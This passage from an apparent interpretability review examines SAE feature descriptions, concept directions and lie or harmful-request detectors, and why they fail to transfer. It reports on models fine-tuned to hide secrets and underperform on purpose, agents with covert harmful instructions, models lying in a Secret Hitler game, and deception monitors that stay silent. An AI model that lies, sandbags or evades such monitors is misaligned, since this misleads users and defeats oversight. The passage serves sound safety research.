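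SAEExplainer learns from these tests. It is a language model that receives a feature's direction and writes several candidate descriptions. Another model writes texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. Training favors high-scoring descriptions over plausible ones that score lower. For one feature, the description changed from "naval ships and their specifications" to one about shipbuilding for the Royal Navy, including cancelled ships, and the share of texts that triggered the feature rose from 0 to 100%.

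This fixes descriptions that are too broad, but it could encourage ones that are too narrow. For the invented feature, "names of bacteria" would score 10, and "names of bacteria or computer viruses" could not score higher, so training would not favour the fuller description.

### The generator's own idea of a concept

Generated inputs are also a probe dataset, and researchers often know even less about where it came from. An image generator asked for a horse will probably put it in a field, because most photographs of horses have one. If a neuron responds to fields, "horse" will then look like a good label, just as it might with real photographs. Asking for a horse in a car park helps, but only if the researcher already suspects that the neuron is responding to the field.

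Image generators also can't draw everything. LINE could not properly test the label "weighted axis" because its generator couldn't draw it. It also missed a feature for graduation clothes, because none of its starting labels were related to them. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect more trouble with medical and satellite images, where generators are weaker. A mistaken description could also do real harm in those fields.

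Artificial inputs are convenient negative examples, but they may be too easy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this can be in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They trained SAEs on vectors representing photographs from ten classes and looked for features, or combinations of features firing together, that identified each class. They then ran two tests on inputs not used to train the SAEs.

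One test used artificial vectors placed along random directions, unlike anything a photograph would produce. When these vectors were given 20% of the weight, only 2.2% of them fell inside the regions that the features marked out for the ten classes. But features chosen to keep the artificial vectors out were worse at recognising real photographs. Their error on photographs rose from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.019 to 0.049 for TopK SAEs.

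In the other test, Zhang and colleagues removed all photographs of one class, a fish called the tench, from the SAEs' training data. They used F1 to measure how well the remaining features could detect tench. F1 combines precision (the share of images picked out that are tench) and recall (the share of tench images that are picked out).

| Type of SAE | F1 when trained with tench | F1 when trained without tench |
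|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Without tench in training, the ReLU features had a precision of 0.94 when they fired together but a recall of only 0.61, so they missed about two in five of the fish. Tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate, so results might be worse for a less distinctive class.

The artificial vectors test whether features stay inactive on inputs that resemble nothing real, while the missing fish tests whether they work on something real but new. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating success on one test as success on the other, and the same warning applies to descriptions. A feature that doesn't fire on random strings of words, or on sentences about an unrelated subject, may still fire on inputs that resemble the described ones but don't fit the description. A chemistry lesson, a crime novel and a question about a medicine's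 safe dose would test a description such as "requests for dangerous information" much better than gibberish would.

### Describing a feature by its effect

All the tests so far measure what activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used two methods to describe features by their effects on the model's output, which greatly reduces the role of a corpus.

*Vocabulary projection* takes the feature's direction v and calculates

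w = W · LayerNorm(v),

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and W is the matrix that turns its final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The largest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, and the lowest to those it suppresses most. GPT-4o mini reads the 50 tokens at each end and writes a description. This needs no probe dataset, although the text used to train the SAE still affects v.

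*Token change* measures a feature's effect by running the model. The team took 32 random prompts of 32 tokens from the Pile, fixed the feature at a high value, and recorded the average change in each token's score. GPT-4o mini then described the tokens that changed most. This method also captures effects that pass through later layers, but it relies on a small probe dataset.

A feature's trigger and its effect can differ considerably. One feature in the study fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and promotes the idea of war. The trigger and effect together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A researcher looking only at the triggers would probably miss the connection to war, and might expect the feature to fire on battles if shown only the effect.

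The team compared the two kinds of description for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed tests of both trigger and effect. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear connection in 13%. In 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and in the other 23%, the effect was a more general version of the trigger. So two good descriptions of the same feature often differ even when the corpus stays the same.

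To test descriptions of a feature's effects, the team fixed the feature at several strengths and let the model continue three short prompts. They did the same for two randomly chosen features. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test and this *output test*.

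| Description based on | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP layers: input / output | GPT-2 small, between layers: input / output | GPT-2 small, MLP layers: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56 / 50 | 44 / 44 | 40 / 34 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20 / 48 | 24 / 43 | 6 / 38 |
| Token change | 25 / 53 | 25 / 43 | 6 / 37 |
| Evidence from all three | 63 / 52 | 60 / 47 | 50 / 37 |

Top-activating examples were much better for predicting what activates a feature. On the output test, the differences between methods are small in these results and sometimes favor top-activating examples, although the paper's main text says that the other methods did better for all models and feature types. The other methods had a clearer advantage for Gemma 2 2B, where about 55–57% of their descriptions passed, compared with 49% of those from top-activating examples.

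For GPT-2's MLP features, every method performed close to chance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers make gradual changes and may be harder to steer. A feature may also have effects that don't show up in the chosen prompts or that are hard to put into words.

Combining the evidence gave the best input score in all three columns and also scored higher than top-activating examples on the output test. Both other methods need much less computation, so there is little reason not to use them alongside a corpus. They don't solve the problem, though, because we can't tell from a description of an effect when the effect will happen.

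### Features that only look dead

In feature catalogues, a feature counts as dead if it never fires on the catalogue's corpus. In some Gemma 2 dictionaries, up to 29% of features were dead by this definition. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Neuronpedia samples about 25,000 passages of 128 tokens each, or 3.2 million tokens in all. A feature that fires once in ten million tokens would probably look dead in a sample that size.

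The team took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead for Gemma 2 2B and tried to activate them. They produced about 1,600 prompts for each feature from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. About 150 were sentences written by Gemini, and the rest were random combinations of up to 32 of those tokens. They counted a feature as revived if any prompt activated it.

They revived 576 features, 31% of the sample. The success rate was 9.1% for features in MLP layers and 62% for those that read the activations passed between layers. (The second figure doesn't quite fit the description of the sample. If the features had been evenly divided between the two types, 491 successes would be 53%.)

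A feature is not dead just because a corpus never activated it, as Paulo and colleagues' comparison of RedPajama and the Pile already suggested. Here, unlike in that comparison, the clues came from the feature's effect on the output.

For 73% of the revived features, a prompt that worked consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single token. Only 12% responded to a sentence written by Gemini. Some of these features may respond to the unusual situation of a lone word at the start of a text rather than to a concept. A few could also have activated by chance, because there were so many attempts and no minimum activation strength. Testing each feature on prompts made for a different feature would show how much the clues helped.

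One revived feature promotes words about players and games, and it fired on a line about player agency and branching narratives. "Gaming" is a reasonable description of its effect but is probably too broad for its trigger, because a feature that responded to games in general would likely have fired somewhere in 3.2 million tokens of ordinary text. The remaining 69% of the sample may be truly dead, or may fire only on inputs that nobody has tried.

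### What steering can and can't settle

Steering, in which researchers set a feature's activation by hand, can test whether the feature affects the model's output, which no corpus can show. If the text changes when only the feature's value is changed, the feature's direction caused the change. A description based on top-activating examples covers only what the feature correlates with. A feature's correlates and its effects can differ, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several scores for predicting activations were negatively correlated with a score based on interventions.

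Steering shows what a feature can do when someone turns it up, which may not be what it normally does. In the output test, the feature stayed at a fixed value on every token, including many where it would never fire. The team chose this value by how much it shifted the model's next-token predictions. When they tried a larger shift, a feature described as about purchasing made the model write "purchase" over and over. That output matches the description perfectly, but the model would be unlikely to write anything like it on its own.

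Steering also has to start from some text, and the three prompts in the output test ("I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:") amount to a very small probe dataset. A feature that closes brackets in code, or makes a chat model refuse a request, might do nothing noticeable after any of them. The comparison with two random features is also lenient, since a vague description could still fit the feature's own steered text better than the two unrelated sets.

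A more demanding experiment would steer each feature on several kinds of text, including passages where it normally fires, and keep its strength within the usual range. It would also set the feature to zero in those passages, since removing a feature the model relies on should have an effect. But a lack of effect would be hard to interpret, because other features may carry the same information.

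## Concept directions tested on data unlike their training data

Researchers found most of the features discussed so far before describing them. For a concept direction, a researcher first picks a name, such as "deception" or "harmful requests", and then fits the direction to a contrast set, made up of examples with and without the concept. The fitting procedure uses whatever best separates the two halves, regardless of the name, and the halves almost always differ in more than one way.

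### Lies that are always told in role-play

Suppose every lie in a contrast set comes from a model playing a pirate, and every true statement comes from the same model playing no character. Playing a pirate moves the activations by 3 along one axis, and lying moves them by 1 along another. The average lie is at (3, 1) and the average true statement is at (0, 0), so subtracting the averages gives the direction (3, 1). Lies in the contrast set score 10 and true statements score 0, and the researcher sets the threshold halfway, at 5.

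| | Activations | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate lying | (3, 1) | 10 | Lie |
| Assistant telling the truth | (0, 0) | 0 | Honest |
| Pirate telling the truth | (3, 0) | 9 | Lie (wrong) |
| Assistant lying | (0, 1) | 1 | Honest (wrong) |

The direction classifies all new examples of the first two kinds correctly and all those of the last two incorrectly. Its AUC on the last two alone is 0, meaning it ranks them exactly backwards. If the contrast set had equal numbers of all four kinds, the pirate component would cancel out and the direction would be (0, 1), which works on all four.

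Real contrast sets have similar gaps. One popular set puts the same factual statements after two instructions, "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the same sentence with "deceptive" replacing "honest". The two halves differ only in the instruction, so the resulting direction detects some effect of having read it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how much such choices matter in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

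### What a failed transfer can mean

If a direction fitted to one kind of lie misses another, the model may have no single concept of lying, and may represent flattering a user and concealing a fraud in unrelated ways. Or it may have such a concept, but the contrast set failed to isolate it, as in the pirate example, where the imaginary model does have an axis for lying.

Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by removing coincidental patterns from the contrast set. If those patterns caused the failure, the probe should get better at detecting other kinds of lie, even without training examples of them. If the model has no shared concept of lying, this won't help, and researchers will need training examples of every kind. The test statements may also not be lies, because a model can believe a false statement it makes.

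### Transfer between kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) built contrast sets for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction (such as "Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Linear probes trained on Llama 3.3 70B's activations for any one kind worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUC of 0.99 on facts about the world.

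The same probes did little better than chance on two other datasets, with an AUC of about 0.55. In the first, *sycophantic lying*, the model answered a science question, and then a user who claimed to be an expert asked it again and stated an answer. Ying and colleagues counted the response as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. In the honest examples, the user had the same biography but stated the model's original answer.

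In the second dataset, *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies here because they went against what the user expected. A direction that tracked literal truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score close to 1, so a score of about 0.55 fits neither. Probes trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, which means they partly reversed the ranking of true and false statements.

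A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even though training on one dataset may not find it. They also argue that directions of all degrees of generality coexist. The result shows that poor transfer between two datasets can't rule out a general direction. But a direction that works on every dataset need not represent a shared concept. If the model represented sycophancy on one axis and factual error on another, the direction (1, 1) could detect both, provided that activations along each axis varied little in the other dataset. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may itself be a sum of specific ones.

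Leaving a kind of lie out of training is a better test of whether the concept is shared. A probe trained on four kinds of truth (all but ethics) reached an AUC of only 0.62 on sycophancy, compared with 0.74 on the base model. The contrast sets were built the same way for both models, so the difference is some evidence that a model's own representations affect transfer. In the Qwen models, however, the gap appeared only when the researchers penalised large weights more heavily.

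The sycophancy dataset may not isolate lying either. The user disagrees with the model's first answer in every dishonest example and agrees with it in every honest one. A direction could separate the two groups by detecting whether the user seems wrong, without representing the model's honesty. A model might also sincerely change its mind after hearing from a Stanford physicist. The model switched its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident, as one would expect if persuasion explained some of the switches.

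Ying and colleagues also looked for directions specific to one kind of truth. They removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. Many of the new probes were accurate on their own kind of truth and close to chance on the others. In the case of fiction, this could mean that the model has a separate concept of fictional truth, or that the false statements, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote, share some quirk.

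Steering gives weak evidence for specific concepts. On factual questions, steering Llama 3.1 8B along most of the specific directions made the correct answer slightly more likely relative to a wrong one, while steering along the general direction made it less likely. The log-probability gap changed by an average of only +0.05 for the specific directions and −0.07 for the general direction.

### Why angles are a poor guide

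The directions for different kinds of truth had cosine similarities close to zero even when they transferred almost perfectly. Ramaswamy and colleagues' directions for ADE20k and Pascal were also nearly perpendicular, so it is unclear what such angles show.

Ying and colleagues used a different measure:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv ÷ √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary along each axis and how these variations go together. The result is the correlation between the scores that the two directions give to the test examples.

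For example, u = (1, 5) and v = (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose the data have variance 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between them. The new measure is then 99.75 ÷ 100.25, or about 0.995. The two directions give almost the same scores because they differ along the second axis, where the data barely vary.

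Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The high figure is partly expected, because the direction trained on the test dataset separates it almost perfectly, and any direction with similar scores must separate it well too. Fitting that direction requires labelled examples from the test dataset, so researchers can use the measure to explain a failure of transfer but not to predict one on an unfamiliar kind of lie. Still, given these results, a large angle between two directions is poor evidence that the model has two concepts.

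### Lies told in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested a real version of the pirate problem. They asked three models 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from *Harry Potter*. This gave 8,916 answers. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered falsely.

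In this form, a detector could classify every answer correctly just by recognising the instruction to play a character. The team therefore made a harder version in which both answers follow that instruction, so the flat-earther sometimes says that the Earth is round.

They also tested whether detectors confuse lying with disobedience. In one example, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false one, "[11]", follows it.

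The team ran eight detectors from earlier work, plus a version of one of them adapted to chats. All were linear, so they differed mainly in their training data. The table shows AUCs for some of them on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Each answer after its own instructions | Both answers after the character's | Disobedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
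| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same chat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements about cities and Spanish words | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier detectors scored reasonably well in the first column, but several did much worse in the second. The third column suggests that these detectors learned to detect rule-breaking, which usually accompanies lying because developers train models to be honest. An AUC of 0.032 means that the detector almost always rated a wrong answer that followed instructions as more honest than a right answer that disobeyed them.

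The last row shows the team's own detector, trained with extra examples in which the model is told to answer "No" to a question whose true answer is "Yes", or the reverse, so that obeying means giving a false answer. This is the missing combination from the pirate table. The training data included no flat-earthers or wizards, but adding these examples raised the detector's AUC on the harder version from 0.885 to 0.975. On Gemma 4 31B, the AUC rose from 0.215 to 0.988, though that version also used questions about chemical symbols. These gains are the clearest evidence in these studies that a contrast set had failed to isolate a concept the model represented.

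The repair is incomplete. As the team admits, the perfect score on the disobedience test is unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate truth from obedience. On Gemma 3 27B, their detector's AUC for the *Harry Potter* wizard was only 0.693. On Gemma 4, the detector trained on replies to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on the disobedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions. This detector must be confusing lies with something that none of the three tests covers.

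The team counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, because it misleads the user whether or not the character believes it. Others might say that a sincere flat-earther isn't lying, because a lie must contradict what the speaker currently believes. A detector that followed the character's beliefs would fail this test but could still be tracking a coherent concept.

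### Targeted and general detectors

If one detector can't cover every kind of deception, researchers could use a separate one for each. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 23 pairs of instructions, most aimed at a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. They tested the resulting detectors on ten datasets.

| Detector | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard "honest" and "deceptive" instructions | 0.689 |
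| Best single detector, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best targeted detector for each dataset | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on a dataset in which models have an incentive to deny facts they know, where instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUC from 0.374 to 0.697. The team concludes that deception is too varied for a universal detector and that organisations should pick detectors to match the threats they care about.

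The 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers picked the best targeted detector for each dataset after seeing the scores. Even if the detectors differed only by luck, the best one would usually beat the standard detector. The researchers call the figure an upper limit and report that tests on synthetic data suggest it is achievable when the kind of deception is known in advance.

Even so, better results from targeted detectors wouldn't show that the model has many concepts of deception. Instructions about pressure may help because the test prompts also put the model under pressure, so the direction picks up the situation as well as the lie. Detectors trained on examples from the test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the two halves of each dataset, but that information could again include coincidental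 differences specific to that dataset.

### How far more varied data solve the problem

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used far more training data in *Telling FIBS*. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, which they call families, including ordinary chats, deception games and false reports about what a software tool returned. They trained four types of detector on it. The simplest averages the outputs of linear probes on six layers, and the most complex is a small transformer.

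They then applied the detectors to a quite different setting, in which AI agents carried out office and programming tasks. Some of the agents also had secret instructions to do something harmful. After each step, the team inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the detector's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On one benchmark, SHADE-Arena, the best detector reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model reading only the agent's visible actions. This is good transfer, and far better than most of the results above.

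It is less clear that variety was responsible. More transcripts helped throughout, with no sign of levelling off at the full dataset. But when the team kept the number of transcripts fixed and changed the number of families, only 16 of 108 comparisons showed a clear gain from more families. With 39,000 transcripts, going from 14 families to 28 changed the average AUC by at most 0.005. The clearest gains were over detectors trained on a single family, a modest 0.016 to 0.049 with 6,000 transcripts. No single family had 15,000 transcripts, so nobody knows how well a large dataset from a single family would do.

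The design of the transcripts may matter more. In about three quarters of them, someone asks a follow-up question, such as whether the model's last answer was accurate, and the contrast set includes all four combinations:

| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Is the reply a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No |
| True | No | Yes |
| False | Yes | Yes |
| False | No | No |

Whether the reply is a lie depends on both the first answer and the word "Yes", so a detector has to combine the two or find where the model has already combined them. Even one family built this way rules out some of the coincidences that spoiled earlier contrast sets.

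More varied training data doesn't reliably help on its own. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) retrained a standard linear detector on the more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues also tested detectors on models fine-tuned to have a secret and deny it. One was trained to treat the user as female, and another to do badly at maths questions in English. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81–0.85 on models prompted to lie, but only 0.50–0.65 on these fine-tuned models. Part of the fall was due to thresholds that didn't suit the new data. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less for the two detectors based on activations,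 from 0.91 and 0.87 to 0.75 for both.

The detectors can be blamed only if the models were lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the reply as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of earlier models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. For their own models, they kept only answers where the written reasoning mentioned the secret. They also checked whether the secret affected other tasks. For example, the model with the secret about the user's gender used feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French.

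Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their detectors on seven of these secrets and one of their own. They got AUCs of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with secrets about gender, and 0.63 on the one that did badly at maths. This is a clear improvement on the earlier detectors, although the two studies didn't use identical tests. But the detectors weren't clearly better than the much simpler method of asking the model whether it answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of the two replies. That method had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer detector.

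The team argues that the low AUC of 0.63 doesn't reflect a failure of the detector, because the model may not have its secret in mind when denying it. When the conversation included an example of the model doing badly on purpose, the AUC rose to 0.93. In another model, whose secret was active only for business customers, the detector flagged 94% of denials to those customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. These results fit the team's explanation, but the explanation risks being circular. If a missed lie can always count as a sincere statement, no result could show that the detector failed. Avoiding this requires independent evidence of what the model believes, such as the French endings.

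### Harmful requests

Directions for harmful requests show the same problem but raise less philosophical difficulty, because researchers don't have to decide what the model believes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of seven models to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets.

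Wang and colleagues then tested the classifiers on datasets they hadn't been trained on. They summarise a drop in accuracy of 15 to 99 percentage points, but accuracy on a new set of harmless requests fell by only 4 to 21 points. On two new sets of harmful requests, it fell by 56 to 99 points, and in the worst case the classifier labelled every request harmless.

A possible reason is the form of the requests. One of the harmful training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, while the harmless set is mostly instructions. A classifier that learned to tell questions from instructions would do very well on this data but would label a harmful instruction harmless.

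The team's other experiments support this kind of explanation. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep the rest of the wording, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers misclassified 63–92% of these harmless sentences as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the sentences, the classifiers classified 83–100% of them correctly. The classifiers also misclassified 40–80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

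Wang and colleagues also found that a simple method that counts words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on familiar data. This shows that the datasets can be separated by vocabulary, but not that the classifiers rely on it. The bread experiment is better evidence of what the classifiers use, because it changes the meaning and keeps the form.

None of the training data paired the phrasing of a harmful request with harmless content, so training didn't penalize the classifiers for relying on the phrasing. The results on the contrast sets don't show that the models lack a representation of harm, and the refusal direction in the small Qwen chat model is some evidence that at least one model has something close to one.

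David and Fomin (2026), two researchers at the security company Zenity, replied in October with *Prompted to Discriminate*. They left out each of 13 collections of requests in turn, trained detectors on the other 12, and tested them on the one left out. Adding a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it as malicious or benign, raised the average AUC by 0.6 to 3.8 points, depending on the model. Asking the model to classify the message as "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, worked about equally well on two of the three models.

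Some of the poor transfer comes from how researchers read the activations, not only from the training data. In Gemma, the added instruction raised the AUC for transfer to an unseen source from 0.74 to 0.93. But David and Fomin don't dispute the main criticism, and they say explicitly that they aren't claiming their detector measures harmfulness.

Without any added instruction, their detector for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of about 0.81 on HarmBench, one of the two harmful datasets on which Wang and colleagues' classifiers did so badly. The comparison is loose because the training data were different. But a classifier can label nearly every harmful request harmless and still rank most of them above ordinary requests, if the new data have shifted all the scores below its threshold. Low accuracy on a dataset with only harmful requests therefore doesn't show that a classifier has completely failed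 to recognise harm.

### Do dictionary features transfer better?

Training an SAE requires no contrast set, so one might hope that its features would avoid these coincidences. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared detectors built on dictionary features with detectors built on full activations in Gemma 2 27B, and found that they performed similarly. That is a modest recommendation, given how the detectors built on full activations did in the team's tests on another model, Mistral Small 3.1 24B:

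| Type of lie | AUC, trained on other data | AUC, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

(The last column comes from activations after a follow-up question about deception, so it isn't an exact ceiling for the column before it.)

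One would expect similar performance if the contrast set is the main problem. The SAE may well have separate features for role-play and lying, but a researcher still uses a contrast set to choose between them. If every lie in that set comes from a role-played pirate, the role-play feature will look like an excellent lie detector. The advantage of an SAE is that someone can notice the mistake by reading the chosen feature's description, if the description is accurate.

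The evidence doesn't show that dictionary features generally transfer better or worse than directions fitted to full activations, and the two may fail in different cases. Dictionary features depend on the SAE's training text as well as the contrast set, so they can miss a concept that was rare in that text. Directions fitted to full activations don't have this limitation.

Superposition is a reason to expect both to have trouble when familiar concepts appear in a new combination. Suppose a model represents three concepts in two dimensions, with fiction as (1, 0), falsehood as (0, 1) and deceit as (0.71, 0.71), and each occurs alone in the training data. A linear probe for deceit can add the two coordinates and use a threshold of 1.2, since deceit scores 1.42 and the other two score 1.

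Suppose the model is given a false statement in a novel, which combines fiction and falsehood at (1, 1). The probe's score is 2, so it classifies the statement as deceit with more confidence than any real case of deceit. An SAE trained to keep total activation low makes the same mistake. As in the dogs and labradors example, one feature along the diagonal requires less total activation than two along the axes, so the deceit feature fires instead of the fiction and falsehood features.

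The linear probe would still fail if the contrast set included false statements from novels. The point for deceit lies inside the triangle formed by the points for fiction, falsehood and their combination, so no straight line can separate it from all three. In this example, no single direction can isolate deceit, even though the model has a distinct concept of it and the contrast set contains every relevant case.

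## Safety-relevant behaviour that labelled features and monitors missed

A feature used as a safety monitor is inactive most of the time. This is reassuring only if the feature would probably have fired had something been wrong. A feature that fires reliably on the text used to write its description may rarely fire on deployment data.

### What silence is worth

Suppose 10% of conversations involve deception, and a "deception" feature fires by mistake on 1% of the honest ones. When the feature doesn't fire, the chance that a conversation is deceptive drops from 10% by an amount that depends on the catch rate, the share of deceptive conversations on which the feature fires.

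| Catch rate | Deceptive but silent | Honest and silent | Chance of deception if silent | Chance of deception if it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 891 | 4.3% | 87% |
| 5% | 95 | 891 | 9.6% | 36% |

Both rows could describe the same feature on different text. A researcher might measure a catch rate of 60% on stories about con artists and assume that it also holds for an AI agent's work reports. If the true rate on those reports is 5%, the researcher will think the risk of deception has more than halved when the feature does not fire, although it has barely changed. Firing is still useful evidence, since it raises the chance of deception from 10% to 36%.

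Catch rates are harder to measure than false alarm rates. Honest conversations are easy to collect, but measuring a catch rate requires conversations that researchers know are deceptive and that resemble those in deployment. Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a feature fires on 12 of 20 such conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 36% to 81%, and the chance that a conversation is deceptive when the feature doesn't fire could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%.

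Watching more features helps only if they miss different cases. Ten features that each independently caught 5% of cases would together catch about 40%, but if they all caught the same 5%, the total would still be 5%.

### Thirty-eight models in a lying game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested labelled features on lies that models told in an adaptation of Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to hidden factions. Their prompt puts the model in the sixth round as the secret leader of one faction. The model wins if the other players elect it president, and two of them have just asked which side it is on. The rules forbid lying but nobody enforces them, and the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models lied at least once. The lying rates are rough, because each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and they varied. Grok 3, for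 example, lied in two trials out of ten.

The team then searched a public catalogue for features of Google's Gemma 2 whose descriptions contained words such as "deception" and "manipulation", and checked whether these features fired on the lies. Four did not fire in most examples: "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

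The paper doesn't give counts or activation strengths for these features, so readers can't calculate a catch rate from this. An appendix lists the features for betrayal and political falsehoods as "consistently flagged", along with the one for secrecy. That may refer to the keyword search, but if it refers to activations, it contradicts the main result.

The secrecy feature isn't clearly a success either. The prompt is full of secret roles and hidden agendas, so a feature for secrecy would probably fire whether or not the model lied. One could test this by keeping the transcript the same but making the model a Liberal, so that "I am a Liberal" is true.

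The silent features were also mostly inactive on selected examples from an earlier study in which GPT-4, acting as a stockbroker, traded on inside information and hid this from its managers. Gemma was therefore reading another model's lies rather than telling its own.

DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B in a version of the game where the factions are snails and slugs, but this steering didn't stop the lies. The leader of the slugs still claimed to be a snail when a feature for tactical deception was set to either its minimum or its maximum. In a comparison test, turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. But turning down a feature that is already inactive should change nothing, so if the Llama features were as inactive as the Gemma ones, the steering result adds little to the first finding.

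There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but made the text much less coherent. Turning up a feature for people falling for trickery could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise wouldn't.

### Why the features might have been silent

At least five explanations fit these results, and each suggests a different test.

| Possible explanation | How to test it |
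|---|---|
| The feature responds to talk about deception | Check that it fires on a story about a con artist and stays silent on a convincing lie |
| The description is wrong | Check whether the feature is silent even on the story |
| The dictionary has no feature for lying | Fit a direction to the model's own lies and see how well a few dictionary features can rebuild it |
| The relevant feature is in another layer or on earlier tokens | Repeat the test with dictionaries for other layers, and on the tokens before the lie |
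| The model doesn't represent a bluff in a game as deception | Compare with lies the model tells outside a game |

A feature for talk about deception would behave exactly as these did. It would activate on stories about betrayal, which contain words like "lied" and "betrayed", but not on a good lie, which reads like an honest statement. Its top-activating examples from web text would mostly be such stories, and "deception and betrayal" would describe them fairly.

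Wrong descriptions are also quite likely. When He and colleagues wrote texts from the same catalogue's default descriptions, most of the texts failed to activate the feature described, so some of the "deception" features might not activate even on a story about a con artist.

It is also plausible that the dictionary lacks the relevant feature, as the small Qwen model's Pile dictionary lacked one for refusal. The Llama dictionary uses activations from layer 50 of 80, and the model may already have computed its answer by then.

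If the model doesn't represent a bluff as deception, the deception features were right not to activate, and the result would be little evidence about a model that deceives its user. Bluffing is part of the game, the other players are scripted, and the team acknowledges that the prompt explicitly encourages competition over honesty. Lie detectors have similar trouble with role-play.

The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations, but they are good evidence against building a deception monitor by searching a catalogue for the word "deception", because that method fails under any of the first four.

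The team had more success without relying on feature descriptions. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information, and the activations of all the features together separated responses that made the trade from refusals. But the features that differed most had descriptions like "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". A response that makes a trade naturally contains quantities and trading code, so the separation may come from the form of the response rather than dishonesty.

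### Google's attack detectors for Gemini

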